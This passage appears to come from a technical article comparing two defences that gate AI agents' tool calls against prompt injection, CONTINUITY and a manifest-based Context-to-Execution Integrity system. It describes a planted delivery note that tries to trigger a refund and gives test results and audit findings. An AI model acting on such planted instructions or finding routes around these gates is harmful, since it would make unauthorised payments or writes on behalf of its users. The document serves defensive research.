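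Switching off individual checks was more informative. Removing the records of where values came from let through 24 of the 128 combinations, and so did removing either the rules about permitted changes or the requirement that every route go through the final component. Removing the rule against increases in authority let none through, because other checks caught the same faults.

CONTINUITY does not make heuristic checks more accurate. If a trusted validator extracts the wrong amount from an invoice, CONTINUITY will protect that wrong amount through to the payment.

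### Context-to-Execution Integrity: one manifest for the whole action

Santos-Grueiro's system, published two months earlier, fixes the action in its final form and rejects any later change. It checks whether the protected fields, the effect and the call itself each have authority, and links all the results to one record of the action, called a manifest.

Suppose a planted delivery note leads the shop's assistant to request a refund. The note's text may appear in a comment, but it can't fill the approval field. An order number from the note can fill the `order` field only if trusted code has validated it for that field. The refund also requires a single-use right, so a retry prompted by the note can't cause a second refund. For a database query, the manifest covers the parsed statement, its parameters, the database role and the permitted writes, so the system can't approve one query and run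 another.

CONTINUITY is more flexible when several components must translate a request, as in a bank's payment system. The manifest is simpler when the shop can finish the whole call before checking it. Both depend on correct policies and validators, and on there being no unguarded route to the tool.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system with running models. On 400 code-repository tasks, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed effect wasn't authorised, and 35 because an authorised action didn't solve the task. These figures alone don't show how many tasks the agents would have completed without the gate.

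On AgentDojo, the system allowed 204 actions, none of which was unauthorised under the written policy, the same standard as for the 174 cases. If the actions were independent, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be as high as 1.5%. The count of 199 safe completions in 720 episodes combines six set-ups, so it isn't the system's success rate.

When four open models wrote 240 actions freely, they proposed 45 with an unauthorised field and 16 unauthorised calls, and the gate let none of these run. In a separate set of 20 attacks, partial versions of the design rejected between 8 and 12, while the full version rejected all 20 and still allowed all six harmless actions.

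Writing policies for 24 tools required Santos-Grueiro to classify 149 fields, 85 of which needed protection, and to write 141 validator tests. An audit of these policies produced 18 findings, nine of high severity, including approvals in plain language and releases that weren't limited to one field. None remained a blocker at the end, but a company that writes its own policies can expect to find similar mistakes, and a deterministic engine will enforce a policy exactly even if it is mistaken.
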